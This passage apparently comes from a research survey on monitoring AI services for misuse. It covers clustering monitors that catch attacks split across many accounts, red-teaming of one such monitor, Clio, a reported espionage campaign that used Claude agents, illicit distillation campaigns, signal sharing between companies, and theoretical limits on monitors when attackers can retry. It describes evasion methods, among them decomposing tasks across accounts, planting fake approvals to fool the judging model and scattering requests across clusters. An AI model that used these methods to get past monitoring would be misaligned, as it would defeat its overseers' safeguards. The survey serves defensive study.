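In symbols, let eₜ be the new vector and cⱼ the centre of cluster *j*. The system picks the cluster with the largest product eₜ · cⱼ, which measures similarity, and the request joins it if that product is at least τ. The cluster goes to the language model when

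s₍₁₎ + s₍₂₎ + … + s₍ₖ₎ > B

where s₍₁₎ to s₍ₖ₎ are the *k* highest scores in the cluster and B is the bound. Each of those scores must also exceed a minimum, so one very high score can't make up for four low ones.

Suppose *k* is 5 and the bound is 2. Five accounts send requests that score 0.35, 0.5, 0.4, 0.45 and 0.4. None of these requests would attract much attention alone, but their scores add up to 2.1, so the language model reads all five together. Its instructions are to treat evidence from several sessions as stronger than repetition within one, and not to refuse a request just because it mentions software vulnerabilities.

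Brown and colleagues argue that the parts of one cyberattack share subtle features because they serve a common goal, and that these features bring the parts' vectors close together. Grouping by similarity could then link parts that otherwise have little in common, such as a login page and a phishing email. This argument is more plausible for an intrusion into one system than for a project whose parts concern different subjects.

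The saving in computation comes from step 3. To cluster a million stored conversations by comparing every pair, the system would need about 500 billion comparisons, and it would have to update the result whenever a request arrived. Comparing only the new request with everything in storage would still take a million. If the million conversations form 10,000 clusters, comparing the request with their centres takes 10,000. The cost of each request is roughly

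standard monitor + d·M + M log M + q·C

where d is the length of a vector, M is the number of clusters, and M log M is the work of sorting the clusters by similarity. C is the cost of calling the language model, and q is 1 when the system calls it and 0 when it doesn't. Because q is nearly always 0, about 99% of requests took hardly any longer than with the standard monitor alone. The remaining 1% or so had to wait for the language model.

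### The experiment

Brown and colleagues hid 50 of their spread attacks in recorded traffic from coding agents and web chats, with either 10 or 100 benign conversations for each harmful one. They repeated the test five times with fresh benign traffic. An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests. The false alarm rate is the share of benign conversations in which the monitor refused any request.

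| Benign conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Benign conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Clustering | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Clustering | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Clustering | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The last two rows are the strongest evidence for the clustering monitor. It interrupted fewer than half as many benign conversations to catch 85% of campaigns. Its lead at a 1.47% false-alarm rate is less certain, because it amounts to five or six campaigns out of 50, and the five repetitions used the same attacks with different benign traffic.

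The clustering monitor also had a shorter time to detection. At the setting with 4.30% false alarms, its time was 25.4 harmful steps, compared with 37.2 for a standard monitor that caught 68.3% of campaigns. Part of this difference arises because the study counts a missed campaign at its full length, so a monitor that catches more campaigns gets a lower time even if it catches none of them sooner.

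A count of steps also doesn't show whether the flag came in time to prevent harm. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, propose a stricter measure for single conversations. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls between the agent's first harmful commitment and the action that completes the attacker's goal. An earlier flag interrupts an agent that has done nothing wrong yet, and a later one comes too late to prevent harm such as data theft. They tested 17 monitor configurations on attacks that a user had split into harmless-looking requests. The best reached an AUC of 0.95 at telling harmful conversations from benign ones, but all 17 did poorly at flagging harm within that window. Nobody has applied this measure to attacks spread over many accounts, where flagging in time should be even harder.

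Catching one helper doesn't stop the attack if the operator only refuses that helper's request. The other helpers can continue, and the supervisor can give the same job to a new account. The operator gains most by using the flag to investigate the whole cluster.

### Two months of red-teaming

Six of the study's authors then attacked successive versions of the monitor for two months, making more than 100,000 attempts in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user identities. A dashboard showed them the suspicion scores and the cluster that each request had joined, which gave them far more information than a real attacker would have. They targeted exercises that GPT-5.2 could solve and weaker models generally couldn't, so success meant getting real help from the stronger model.

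Brown and colleagues' system had two weaknesses. First, superficial changes to the text could scatter one attack over neighbouring clusters, so that no cluster collected enough evidence in time. The researchers responded by matching each request to a set of related clusters instead of only the nearest. Second, ambiguous requests stayed in a cluster's memory for too long and caused false alarms about honest users, so the system now removes duplicates and passes on only the most suspicious items. The study gives no before-and-after figures for either change.

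Some attackers tried to deceive the language model that judges the clusters, for example by planting fake approvals in their text. The monitor caught 528 of 644 such sessions (82%). It also caught all 29 sessions in which the attacker split a task within one conversation.

The monitor also helped against ordinary jailbreaks, which the red-teamers hadn't expected. Someone developing a jailbreak usually tries many variants, often in new sessions or under new identities. Each attempt may look ambiguous on its own, but the variants resemble each other and fall into the same clusters. The monitor flagged jailbreaks more often as related activity built up in other sessions. Within a single conversation, the flagging rate rose over the first few thousand tokens and then levelled off.

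This may be the more useful result in practice, since clustering systems are good at finding repeated variants. It is unclear how well the result would hold on a busy service, because the red-teamers could work in isolated copies of the monitor's memory, which may have contained little legitimate traffic, and the study reports no false alarm rate for the exercise.

### When attacks are rarer

False alarms are a problem even when one conversation in 100 is harmful, which is probably a far higher share than most services have. In a stream of 27,200 benign conversations and 272 harmful ones, a monitor with a false alarm rate of 1.47% would interrupt about 400 benign conversations. Even if it refused something in every harmful conversation, only 40% of the conversations it interrupted would be harmful. On a service with 100 million conversations, of which 1,000 are harmful, the same rate would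 interrupt about 1.5 million benign ones. At best, roughly one interruption in 1,500 would be correct, which is too few to justify refusals, let alone bans. The scores could still help investigators choose which clusters to read first.

An operator could raise the thresholds, but detection would still get harder as traffic grows. A busy cluster collects more innocent requests with high scores, as the 30-request buffer does over a long history. These requests can push the sum past the bound when there is no attack, and they can displace an attack's fragments from the evidence the language model reads.

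The experiment shows some of this effect. The clustering monitor could catch about 85% of campaigns with a false alarm rate of roughly 3% when there were 10 benign conversations per harmful one, but catching the same share required a rate of 4.3% when there were 100. Brown and colleagues say that its advantage over the standard monitor persists but narrows as benign traffic grows very large. The table doesn't show the narrowing clearly, because its paired figures come from different false alarm rates. The experiment didn't test ratios above 100 to 1, so the size of the advantage at 10,000 to 1 is unknown.

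The kind of benign traffic matters as well as the amount. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested an adaptation of the clustering monitor on 91 programming tasks that models refuse when asked for the whole task. They split each task into requests that a model would answer, then collected 11,393 benign requests for the same pieces of functionality. A monitor could block at most 1% of these lookalikes and 0.5% of unrelated traffic.

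Within those limits, the clustering monitor stopped no attacks. It recognised requests for the relevant functions well (an AUROC of 0.97 against unrelated traffic), but it couldn't distinguish an attacker's request from an honest programmer's request for the same function (0.50, which is chance). This isn't a direct replication, because the adapted version received only the requests, while the original monitor also gets the agents' work. The result is consistent with the proof by Sun and colleagues that no monitor can reliably stop such attacks while placing little burden on honest users if it can't link the accounts and attackers can keep retrying.

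The two studies differ mainly in how much evidence each fragment provides. Brown and colleagues built attacks that left suspicious traces in many sessions, and clustering could combine those traces. If honest people request every fragment just as often as attackers do, clustering has no evidence to combine.

*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), from the same laboratory as the stricter test, uses an embedding model trained to give nearby vectors to the parts of one harmful project, even when the parts concern different subjects. This model may also group requests from honest people who discuss related topics, so a second, general-purpose embedding model acts as a check. The system uses no account data and calls no language model. On a collection of 3.62 million requests, it detected more than 76% of harmful projects with a false alarm rate below 0.2%.

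TwinGate did much worse in the later test. At settings that met only the limit for lookalikes, it blocked between 43% and 63% of ordinary traffic, and at the setting that met both limits it blocked nothing. Some of the gap may be because TwinGate was trained on harmful questions from publicly available safety benchmarks, while the later test used programming tasks.

### The privacy cost of reading across users

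An account monitor compares customers only with their own past. A clustering monitor stores excerpts from different customers' conversations together, and a language model reads them side by side. Most of those customers will be honest. The operator could expose less by keeping only vectors and scores for most requests, but the language model needs the text of the excerpts it reads.

Clustering can also harm honest customers. If an honest engineer's request is in the same cluster as an attacker's requests, the language model uses those requests as evidence when judging the engineer's, and may refuse it because of them. The engineer would struggle to appeal, because the operator can't explain the decision without disclosing something about another customer's conversations.

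Such a system does not cover business customers who require zero data retention. Anthropic plans to keep records in storage that the customer controls, which would let a detector connect that customer's own sessions. Connecting them with another customer's sessions would require some information to leave that storage, so an attacker who spreads work over stolen accounts from several companies would be harder to detect.

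### Clio

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes an Anthropic system that summarises conversations in bulk so that analysts can study patterns without reading what individual users wrote. Claude first answers a question about each conversation in a sample, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out private details. An embedding model turns the answers into vectors, and the k-means algorithm groups them into clusters. Claude then writes a title and a short description for each cluster and arranges the clusters from broad topics to narrow ones.

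Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. In a test on nearly 20,000 synthetic chats with known topics, it recovered the right category 94% of the time. Because it processes a whole sample at once, it can discover a campaign only after the fact and can't block a request as it arrives.

When Anthropic uses Clio for research, the system discards any cluster with too few conversations or accounts, and Claude checks the remaining descriptions for private information. Tamkin and colleagues found no private information in the final clusters from 5,000 conversations. However, *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed on a local copy of Clio that an outsider could plant conversations that made the summaries reveal the illness in another user's synthetic medical chat. With Claude models and 100,000 chats, the attack worked on only about 2% of targets.

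Anthropic replies in its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) that planting conversations is possible but "far out of proportion to the reward", partly because an outsider wouldn't know when sampling takes place. The appendix also reports that privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks on published clusters and couldn't identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues answer that the audit didn't consider an attacker who learns about a study from the researchers involved.

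For safety investigations, Anthropic turns off the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and authorised staff can trace a cluster back to individual accounts. Anthropic has to identify accounts to act against them, but users' privacy then depends on who has access and what they do with it. *Clio* (2024), Anthropic's public announcement of the system, acknowledges that some users may find it invasive.

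Clio has found abuse that no single conversation revealed. In one case, many accounts were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke the rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together to produce spam and removed them. Anthropic doesn't ban accounts based on a cluster alone. A person reviews the conversations first, which protects honest users whose activity resembles that of the others. In 2026, Anthropic renamed the system Anthropic Insights and began running studies for outside researchers. These studies can also produce leads, since Anthropic (2026) says its safety team receives the aggregate data when they turn up violations.

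The system can also reveal other detectors' mistakes. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude rate how concerning each conversation was, then compared each cluster's average rating with how often Anthropic's classifiers had flagged its conversations. The two measures broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. Where they disagreed, the team found that the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text and wrongly flagged people who wanted help with their CVs. Such comparisons give an operator some idea of what its detectors miss in live traffic, although both measures may miss the same well-disguised attack.

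Clio detects patterns that recur across many conversations, so it is poor at finding rare events. Tamkin and colleagues warn that it won't find a single case of extreme misuse. A spam network produces a recurring pattern because spam depends on volume. Someone who splits one intrusion among five accounts may leave only a handful of conversations, each of which fits easily into a large, ordinary cluster about programming.

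## Campaigns found on commercial services and the sharing of signals between companies

Most of what outsiders know about real campaigns comes from the companies whose services the attackers used. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that used Claude to attack roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions and believes the Chinese state sponsored the group.

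### An espionage campaign, from flag to ban

The group had built a program that split each intrusion into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave them to separate Claude agents. Each job looked legitimate by itself. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. The program kept track of the whole attack and carried results from one session to the next, while people chose the targets and approved the major steps. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

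The deception worked until "the sustained nature of the attack" triggered detection. Anthropic doesn't name the detector, but it describes patterns that show up only in a record of many requests. At its peak the campaign carried out several operations a second, which no person could do by typing. Claude also read far more data than it wrote, and investigators concluded it was sorting stolen files. Neither pattern proves an attack, because legitimate coding agents also work fast and read a lot. The targets are better evidence, since few genuine testers would have permission to break into so many unrelated organisations.

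During the ten-day investigation, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Its investigators used Claude to work through the large volume of records. Afterwards the company improved its cyber classifiers and began prototyping detectors to catch autonomous attacks earlier.

This was only a partial success, because some intrusions had already worked. Anthropic didn't say how long the campaign had run before the first flag, so outsiders can't judge how much an earlier flag would have prevented. It also didn't publish its evidence for the link to the Chinese state, or technical details that would let others check it.

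### What 832 banned accounts show

An operator needs more than a single case to know which behaviours to look for. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched a summary of each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, which gave 13,873 observations. They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding ratings for the actor, Claude's contribution and the actual or possible impact. Because they added the ratings instead of multiplying them, someone who has built working malware but has no known victim still scores above zero.

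The number of techniques an account used was a poor guide to its risk. The espionage group scored 100 with 30 techniques, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30. The strongest marker of risk was lateral movement, which means going from one compromised machine to others on the same network. The 54 accounts that used Claude for it had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Some of that gap may come from the scoring, which already counts how harmful the requested help was. Anthropic has since extended its classifiers and probes to techniques associated with high scores.

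The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They included only accounts with enough recorded activity to classify, so an attacker whom Anthropic stopped after two requests probably isn't in the data.

The study includes no legitimate accounts for comparison, so operators can't use it to calculate the likelihood ratios they need to set thresholds. Some legitimate users, such as penetration testers, also practise lateral movement.

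### Copying a model through thousands of accounts

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. Anthropic restricts the use of Claude's answers to train competing systems, and it doesn't sell access to Claude in China. The company uses the term "illicit distillation" for covert, large-scale copying without permission.

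Classifiers for dangerous content are little help against distillation attacks, because the requests are mostly coding and reasoning problems. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its full reasoning. Any customer might send such a prompt, but when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations of it, they appear to be generating training data.

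In that February announcement, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of generating more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times, as if a program were balancing the load between them. Moonshot used many kinds of account, which made its campaign harder to recognise as one operation, but request metadata matched the public profiles of its senior staff. Anthropic compared the timing of MiniMax's traffic with the company's public product plans. That would be weak evidence alone, since AI companies release models often, but Anthropic also had metadata and signs of shared infrastructure.

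Anthropic also built classifiers to detect this kind of copying. Some flag prompts that get a model to write out its reasoning, which is especially valuable as training data. Others flag coordinated activity across many accounts.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes much larger campaigns:

| Accused company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
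|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Traffic per account varied widely between campaigns. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from just over 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account, which is one every 100 seconds around the clock. A simple volume check should flag such accounts. But in one ten-day period, Moonshot sent almost 300,000 of its customers' requests through 5,380 accounts. If it spread them evenly, each account sent fewer than six a day, which is less than many ordinary users send.

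In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. They recommended watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, heavy use compared with the subscription, and traffic on the scale of a large business. These signals fit Alibaba's accounts well, but they would probably not reveal Moonshot's, which an operator could find only by linking the accounts to one another.

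### Why Anthropic looks for the organisation first

Chinese companies usually reach Claude through proxy services, known as transfer stations, that resell access. These services open accounts with false identities and stolen cards, or use API keys stolen from real customers. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced each account that Anthropic banned, so banning accounts one at a time achieves little. Anthropic says it tries to attribute the activity to a specific organisation before it acts, so that it can act against the whole campaign.

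Linking accounts to a proxy network is easier than linking them to the company behind the requests. The networks mix requests used for copying with unrelated customers' traffic, and some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

The text of a request can mislead investigators about who is responsible for it. Anthropic reports that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers and kept exchanges for training. One of those customers, an engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company, pasted in internal code and working credentials, believing that Moonshot's Kimi model was answering. An investigator going by the content would have blamed the engineer.

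Waiting for attribution lets the copying continue. Anthropic didn't wait in the espionage case, presumably because each extra day put more victims at risk. In less certain cases, such as when its systems detect signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, Anthropic can ask the user to verify their identity, and it bans the account only if the user fails to do so.

### The replies, and how far to trust the figures

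In June, Chen and Zhang (2026) reported on the accusation against Alibaba for the state-run Global Times, in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment at the time. They quoted Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at SenseTime, who called the allegations an attempt to hold back China's progress. Anthropic later accused SenseTime of distillation as well.

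In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson called the American accusations groundless and without legal basis, described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and threatened countermeasures. Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry dismissed the agencies' advisory as smears. But at private talks in July, Chinese regulators were open to acting against intellectual property theft, though they made no concrete commitments, according to a US official cited in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters story.

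The commerce ministry is right that distillation is normal, and Anthropic agrees. Anthropic's complaint is about fake accounts, stolen cards and broken terms of service, which the ministry's statement doesn't address. The ministry also says that American companies distil Chinese models. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, supports this and describes Western laboratories using Chinese models as teachers. But the developers of those models released them openly, so nobody needs a false identity to use them.

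All the counts of exchanges and accounts come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses and used the February announcement to argue for export controls on chips. Its figures for Alibaba have also changed. In June, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) described a letter in which Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, or about 640,000 a day. The September total for May to July works out at two and a half times that rate. Outsiders can't tell whether the campaign grew or Anthropic traced more accounts to Alibaba.

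Some outside evidence supports the general charge. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, and found researchers openly describing how they trained models on American ones. In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for small Qwen models. The documents confirm the practice, but not the fraudulent accounts or the scale. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several factors, as AsiaOne reports.

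The US agencies' advisory is weaker confirmation than it appears. NSA, CISA and FBI say that DeepSeek copied models "between late 2024 and mid-2025", but their list of those models includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic didn't release until the end of September 2025. They also list gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download, among the models that Moonshot used. These slips suggest that nobody checked the details carefully, though they don't show that the accusation is false.

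### What OpenAI and Google report

OpenAI's recent threat reports deal mainly with propaganda and fraud. *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026), for example, describes a Russian group that ran a fake research centre in Latin America and an Iranian group that planted articles under invented journalists' names. OpenAI banned both groups' accounts.

In the Russian case, a detector that looked for propaganda would have found little. The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, according to a blog summary of the case, Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Antoniuk (2026) explains in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of what the centre published was original research by local staff who apparently didn't know whom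 they worked for. The internal reports were probably much better evidence than the propaganda would have been, because they described the operation itself. But the operators were also boasting to their boss, so the reports' claims of success need independent checking.

In another campaign, each piece of content looked harmless on its own. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, from June, describes accounts, probably from China, that generated social media comments saying data centres were raising families' electricity bills. Many Americans believe this and say so. OpenAI objected to the covert coordination, which could not be detected from any single comment.

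Outside evidence can settle a case that a company's own logs leave open. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes accounts whose activity overlapped with that of hacking groups already tracked by two security firms, Proofpoint and Volexity. At least one ChatGPT account had been registered with an email address reportedly also used to send phishing messages. OpenAI's logs could contain the address, but evidence of the phishing could come only from the victims' side.

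Google's reporting overlaps more with Anthropic's. Its Threat Intelligence Group has documented attempts to extract Gemini's abilities and found that they increased over the preceding year, according to the law and policy site Just Security. This supports the claim that copying is a problem for the whole industry, but it is not evidence for or against Anthropic's particular figures. Readers also can't rank the companies by the number of campaigns they publish, because a company with poor detectors would have little to report.

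### How companies pass on what they find

The simplest signal to share is an indicator, such as a web domain, an email address or a network address that an attacker used. The recipient can search its own records for a match without knowing how the sender's detectors work.

One fraud case shows why different recipients need different information. Anthropic found that a Chinese studio was running more than 20 dating apps, on which over 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. The studio advertised the service as fully human. Claude wrote the personas' messages, another model suggested replies for paid workers, and a third made profile pictures. The instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, and the fraud wasn't visible in any one exchange. Anthropic published the domains, a network address and the apps' identifiers. It told Apple and Google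 how the apps got through store reviews, and it told the other AI companies how the studio was using their models.

A company can also come across an attack on a competitor. Anthropic found that Zhipu had taken answers from another American company's model and was using Claude to grade them. Just Security reports that in 2024 Microsoft's security researchers noticed people with alleged links to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. Both cases support the observation in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform.

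OpenAI, Anthropic and Google coordinate against distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most advanced models, according to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai. Anthropic also says it sends technical indicators to other laboratories, cloud providers and the authorities, and that partners who had seen the same actors helped confirm some of its attributions in February. Such confirmation is strongest when the partner noticed the activity independently. If the partner searched only because Anthropic sent it a list, the two findings share a source, like those of Zanolini's payment monitors, which read the same invoice.

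Governments mostly share in the other direction, by sending out general warnings. In the September advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI name companies, describe their methods, and urge AI developers, cloud platforms and API resellers to compare their records. The agencies allowed anyone to pass the advisory on, and WaterISAC's *Joint Advisory* (2026) shows that a security network for water utilities had circulated it within two days. The accused can also read anything made public, so account-level details have to be shared privately.

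Public incident databases help researchers track the kinds of harm people report, but they can't be used to block accounts and can repeat a disputed claim as fact. For example, the summary in the OECD's *US Accuses Chinese AI Firms of Systematic Theft of AI Models* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, begins with an accusation and in the next sentence calls the alleged conduct "industrial-scale theft".

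### Barriers to sharing

Distillation isn't illegal in itself, so a company that finds it can't always go to the police. Osmonbekov (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* that existing export controls don't cover unauthorised distillation at scale. Fudan University notes that both houses of the US Congress are working on legislation. Stealing cards and keys is an ordinary crime, but prosecuting people in another country is difficult.

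Competition law also constrains cooperation between companies. Rivals can probably exchange facts about an attack safely, but if they agree on which customers to refuse, they may look like a cartel. They also have commercial reasons to hold back, because competitors can learn from an honest account of a successful attack where a company's defences are weak and perhaps who its customers are.

Privacy may be the hardest problem, since the evidence consists partly of other people's conversations. Anthropic says the traffic that Xiaomi replayed through Claude contained names, contact details and company data from hundreds of Xiaomi's users. Those users had done nothing wrong, and sending the text to another company or a government would expose them again. Companies can limit this by exchanging hashes, which are scrambled versions of identifiers such as email addresses. The recipient scrambles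 its own customers' addresses in the same way and looks for matches. This protects users only partly, because anyone with the list can scramble millions of guessed addresses and see which ones appear.

Shared lists also spread mistakes. Alibaba's accounts used residential proxies, which route traffic through the internet connections of ordinary homes, so an address on a list may belong to a family with no part in the campaign. If one company lists an honest user by mistake, that user could lose access to several services, and each ban would seem to confirm the others. Companies that receive a list would do better to check a matching account more closely than to ban it because of the match.

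The agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers get. If a detector flags an honest customer by mistake, altering the answers has the same drawback as the hidden safeguards that Anthropic dropped from Fable 5.

### What no company can see

Companies can share only the records they hold, and the developer of an openly released model receives no prompts, account details or flags when people download it and run it on their own machines. This part of the market is large. Alibaba's Qwen models were the basis for 69% of new adaptations of open models by February 2026, up from 1% in January 2024, according to figures that Sequoia Capital cites.

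Distillation adds to this blind spot. Each request a company makes while copying Claude passes through Anthropic's detectors, but once the company has trained its own model on the answers, it can use the copied abilities without contacting Anthropic. According to MyJoyOnline, Reuters found that researchers with links to China's military widely use distillation to build small, specialised models that run locally.

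Private deployments leave a narrower gap, because a provider that discards a customer's prompts after processing can still check each one as it arrives. But it can't recheck them when another company sends an indicator a month later. Anthropic lists abuse of zero data retention among the ways state-linked researchers avoided its controls.

When customers use a model through a reseller, the provider has a record of their requests but can't tell who made each one. Anthropic found one account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One of them spent about an hour drafting a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. A stateful monitor would treat the account's messages as one person's history. It could miss the grant application among the other customers' requests, or combine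 innocent requests from different customers into what looks like one harmful project.

Some resellers also save their customers' conversations with Claude and sell them. SenseTime bought such transcripts for its training data, according to Anthropic. The original requests came from people using Claude for their own purposes, so even a complete record of Anthropic's traffic would contain no sign of the buyer.

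## What attackers learn from repeated attempts, and how defenders raise the cost

An attacker can tell whether a request got past the detectors of a guarded AI service by whether it was answered or refused, and can then change the request, the account or the service and try again. The operator learns less from the same exchange, because it can't tell from a refusal whether the detector stopped an attacker or misjudged an honest user.

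### The arithmetic of retries

If a detector stops each attempt 90% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 41% for five attempts and 88% for twenty. A 90% detection rate therefore gives little protection against someone who can keep trying without penalty.

The picture changes if each flag costs the attacker an account. With a detection rate of p, the average number of accounts lost before the first success is

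p / (1 − p)

At 90% that is nine accounts, at 95% it is 19, and at 99% it is 99, so small improvements to an already good detector greatly increase the number of accounts an attacker uses up.

A project split into parts is harder to complete, because the attacker has to get every part through. If the detector still stops 90% of attempts, the chances for a project with four parts are:

| Attempts at each part | Chance of getting one part | Chance of getting all four |
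|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.01% |
| 5 | 41% | 2.8% |
| 20 | 88% | 60% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 98% |

An attacker who persists until all four parts get through loses 36 accounts on average.

Real attempts aren't independent. A detector usually gives the same text the same score each time, so repeating a request works less often than the table suggests. But an attacker who learns from each result can succeed more often than that. Once one version of a request works, the attacker can reuse it until the operator changes the detector. The first success may use up nine accounts, and later ones almost none.

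An operator can make retries less useful by becoming stricter after each flag. OpenAI treats accounts it rates as higher risk more conservatively, and has also trained GPT-6 Astra to adjust its behaviour for flagged users. Suppose an attacker's first attempt has a 10% chance of success, every failed attempt is flagged, and each flag halves the chance for the next attempt. The chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is then 18% instead of 41%, and it stays below 19% no matter how long the attacker continues. But a false alarm makes an honest user more likely to face another, and an attacker can reset the odds by opening a new account.

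### A limit on what any monitor can do

In August 2026, Sun and colleagues worked out what an operator can achieve when attackers can always start again under a new identity. They considered harmful tasks that an attacker splits into parts, where honest users ask for the same parts and the service can't link the attacker's accounts. If the attacker gets one attempt at each part, then for any monitor

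attack success rate ≥ 1 − B/D

B is the number of harmless requests that the operator blocks, on average, during one attack campaign. D is the fewest harmless requests it would have to block to be certain of stopping every task. (The success rate here is for whichever task the operator protects least well.)

The attacker needs every part of a task, so the operator has to block only one. The operator can't tell the attacker's request for that part from honest ones, so to be sure of blocking it, the operator must block them all. To turn away the fewest honest people, the operator blocks the part that the fewest of them want. D is the number of honest people who want that part, added up over all the tasks.

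Suppose there are three harmful tasks, and their least popular parts attract 20, 30 and 50 honest requests, so D is 100. An operator willing to block only ten harmless requests on average can do no better than to block all 100 with a probability of 10% and otherwise block none, so attacks succeed at least 90% of the time. This is because the requests look alike, so any rule blocks the attacker's request with the same probability as each honest one.

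The experiment used 91 programming tasks and 11,393 harmless lookalikes, and D was 1,998, or 17.5% of the lookalikes. Under a 1% cap, the operator can block about 114 lookalikes, which leaves attack success at 94% or more. An operator could do better on average by protecting only the tasks that require blocking the fewest lookalikes and leaving the rest unprotected. Stopping a quarter of the tasks would require blocking 2.2% of the lookalikes.

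Defenders do much better when honest requests for the same parts come from familiar accounts and the attacker's come from new ones. An ideal monitor could then stop every single-attempt attack by blocking 0.8% of the lookalikes. Retries remove this advantage. With blocking capped at 1%, attack success in this example rises from zero with one attempt to 37% with two and 92% with sixteen.

#### The ten policies

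Sun and colleagues then tested ten policies, which could block at most 1% of the lookalikes and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. All ten either failed to stop the attacks or exceeded a cap. One of the ten was no defence at all, and another had exact information about which part each request would supply, which no real operator has. These are some of the results when the attacker had one attempt at each part:

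| Policy | Attacks that succeeded | Lookalikes blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% |
| Clustering monitor | 100% | 0% |
| Monitor with a running summary of earlier requests | 97.6% | 0.6% |
| Classifier based on words and characters | 94.6% | 1.3% |
| Matching requests to known parts of harmful tasks | 93.9% | 1.4% |
| Exact knowledge of each part, pooled across all users | 0% | 22.3% |

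The monitor with the running summary was the only realistic policy that stopped any attacks while staying within both caps, and it stopped about one in forty. On kinds of task absent from its training and calibration, it stopped 97% of attacks, but only by blocking 65% of the lookalikes.

The language models that judged requests in these tests had only 2 billion parameters, so a company could probably improve on the middle rows of the table. The last row suggests that the improvement would be limited, because even with perfect recognition, stopping every attack meant blocking more than a fifth of the lookalikes. When that policy kept a separate record for each visible account, it stopped no attacks from fresh accounts.

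Sun and colleagues also simulated attackers who learned from the monitor. An attacker who stuck to one approach succeeded in 47% of cases. A standard learning algorithm that received only a yes or no for each request reached 99.4%, almost matching an attacker who knew the true odds from the start.

### What the limit assumes

The limit treats new accounts as free. If a new account costs $20 and the detector stops 90% of attempts, an attacker loses nine accounts on average for each success, which costs $180. If a check on new customers raises the price of an account to $200, those nine cost $1,800, and a project that needs four successes costs $7,200. These prices are invented. A well-funded group could pay any of them, but someone acting alone might not be able to.

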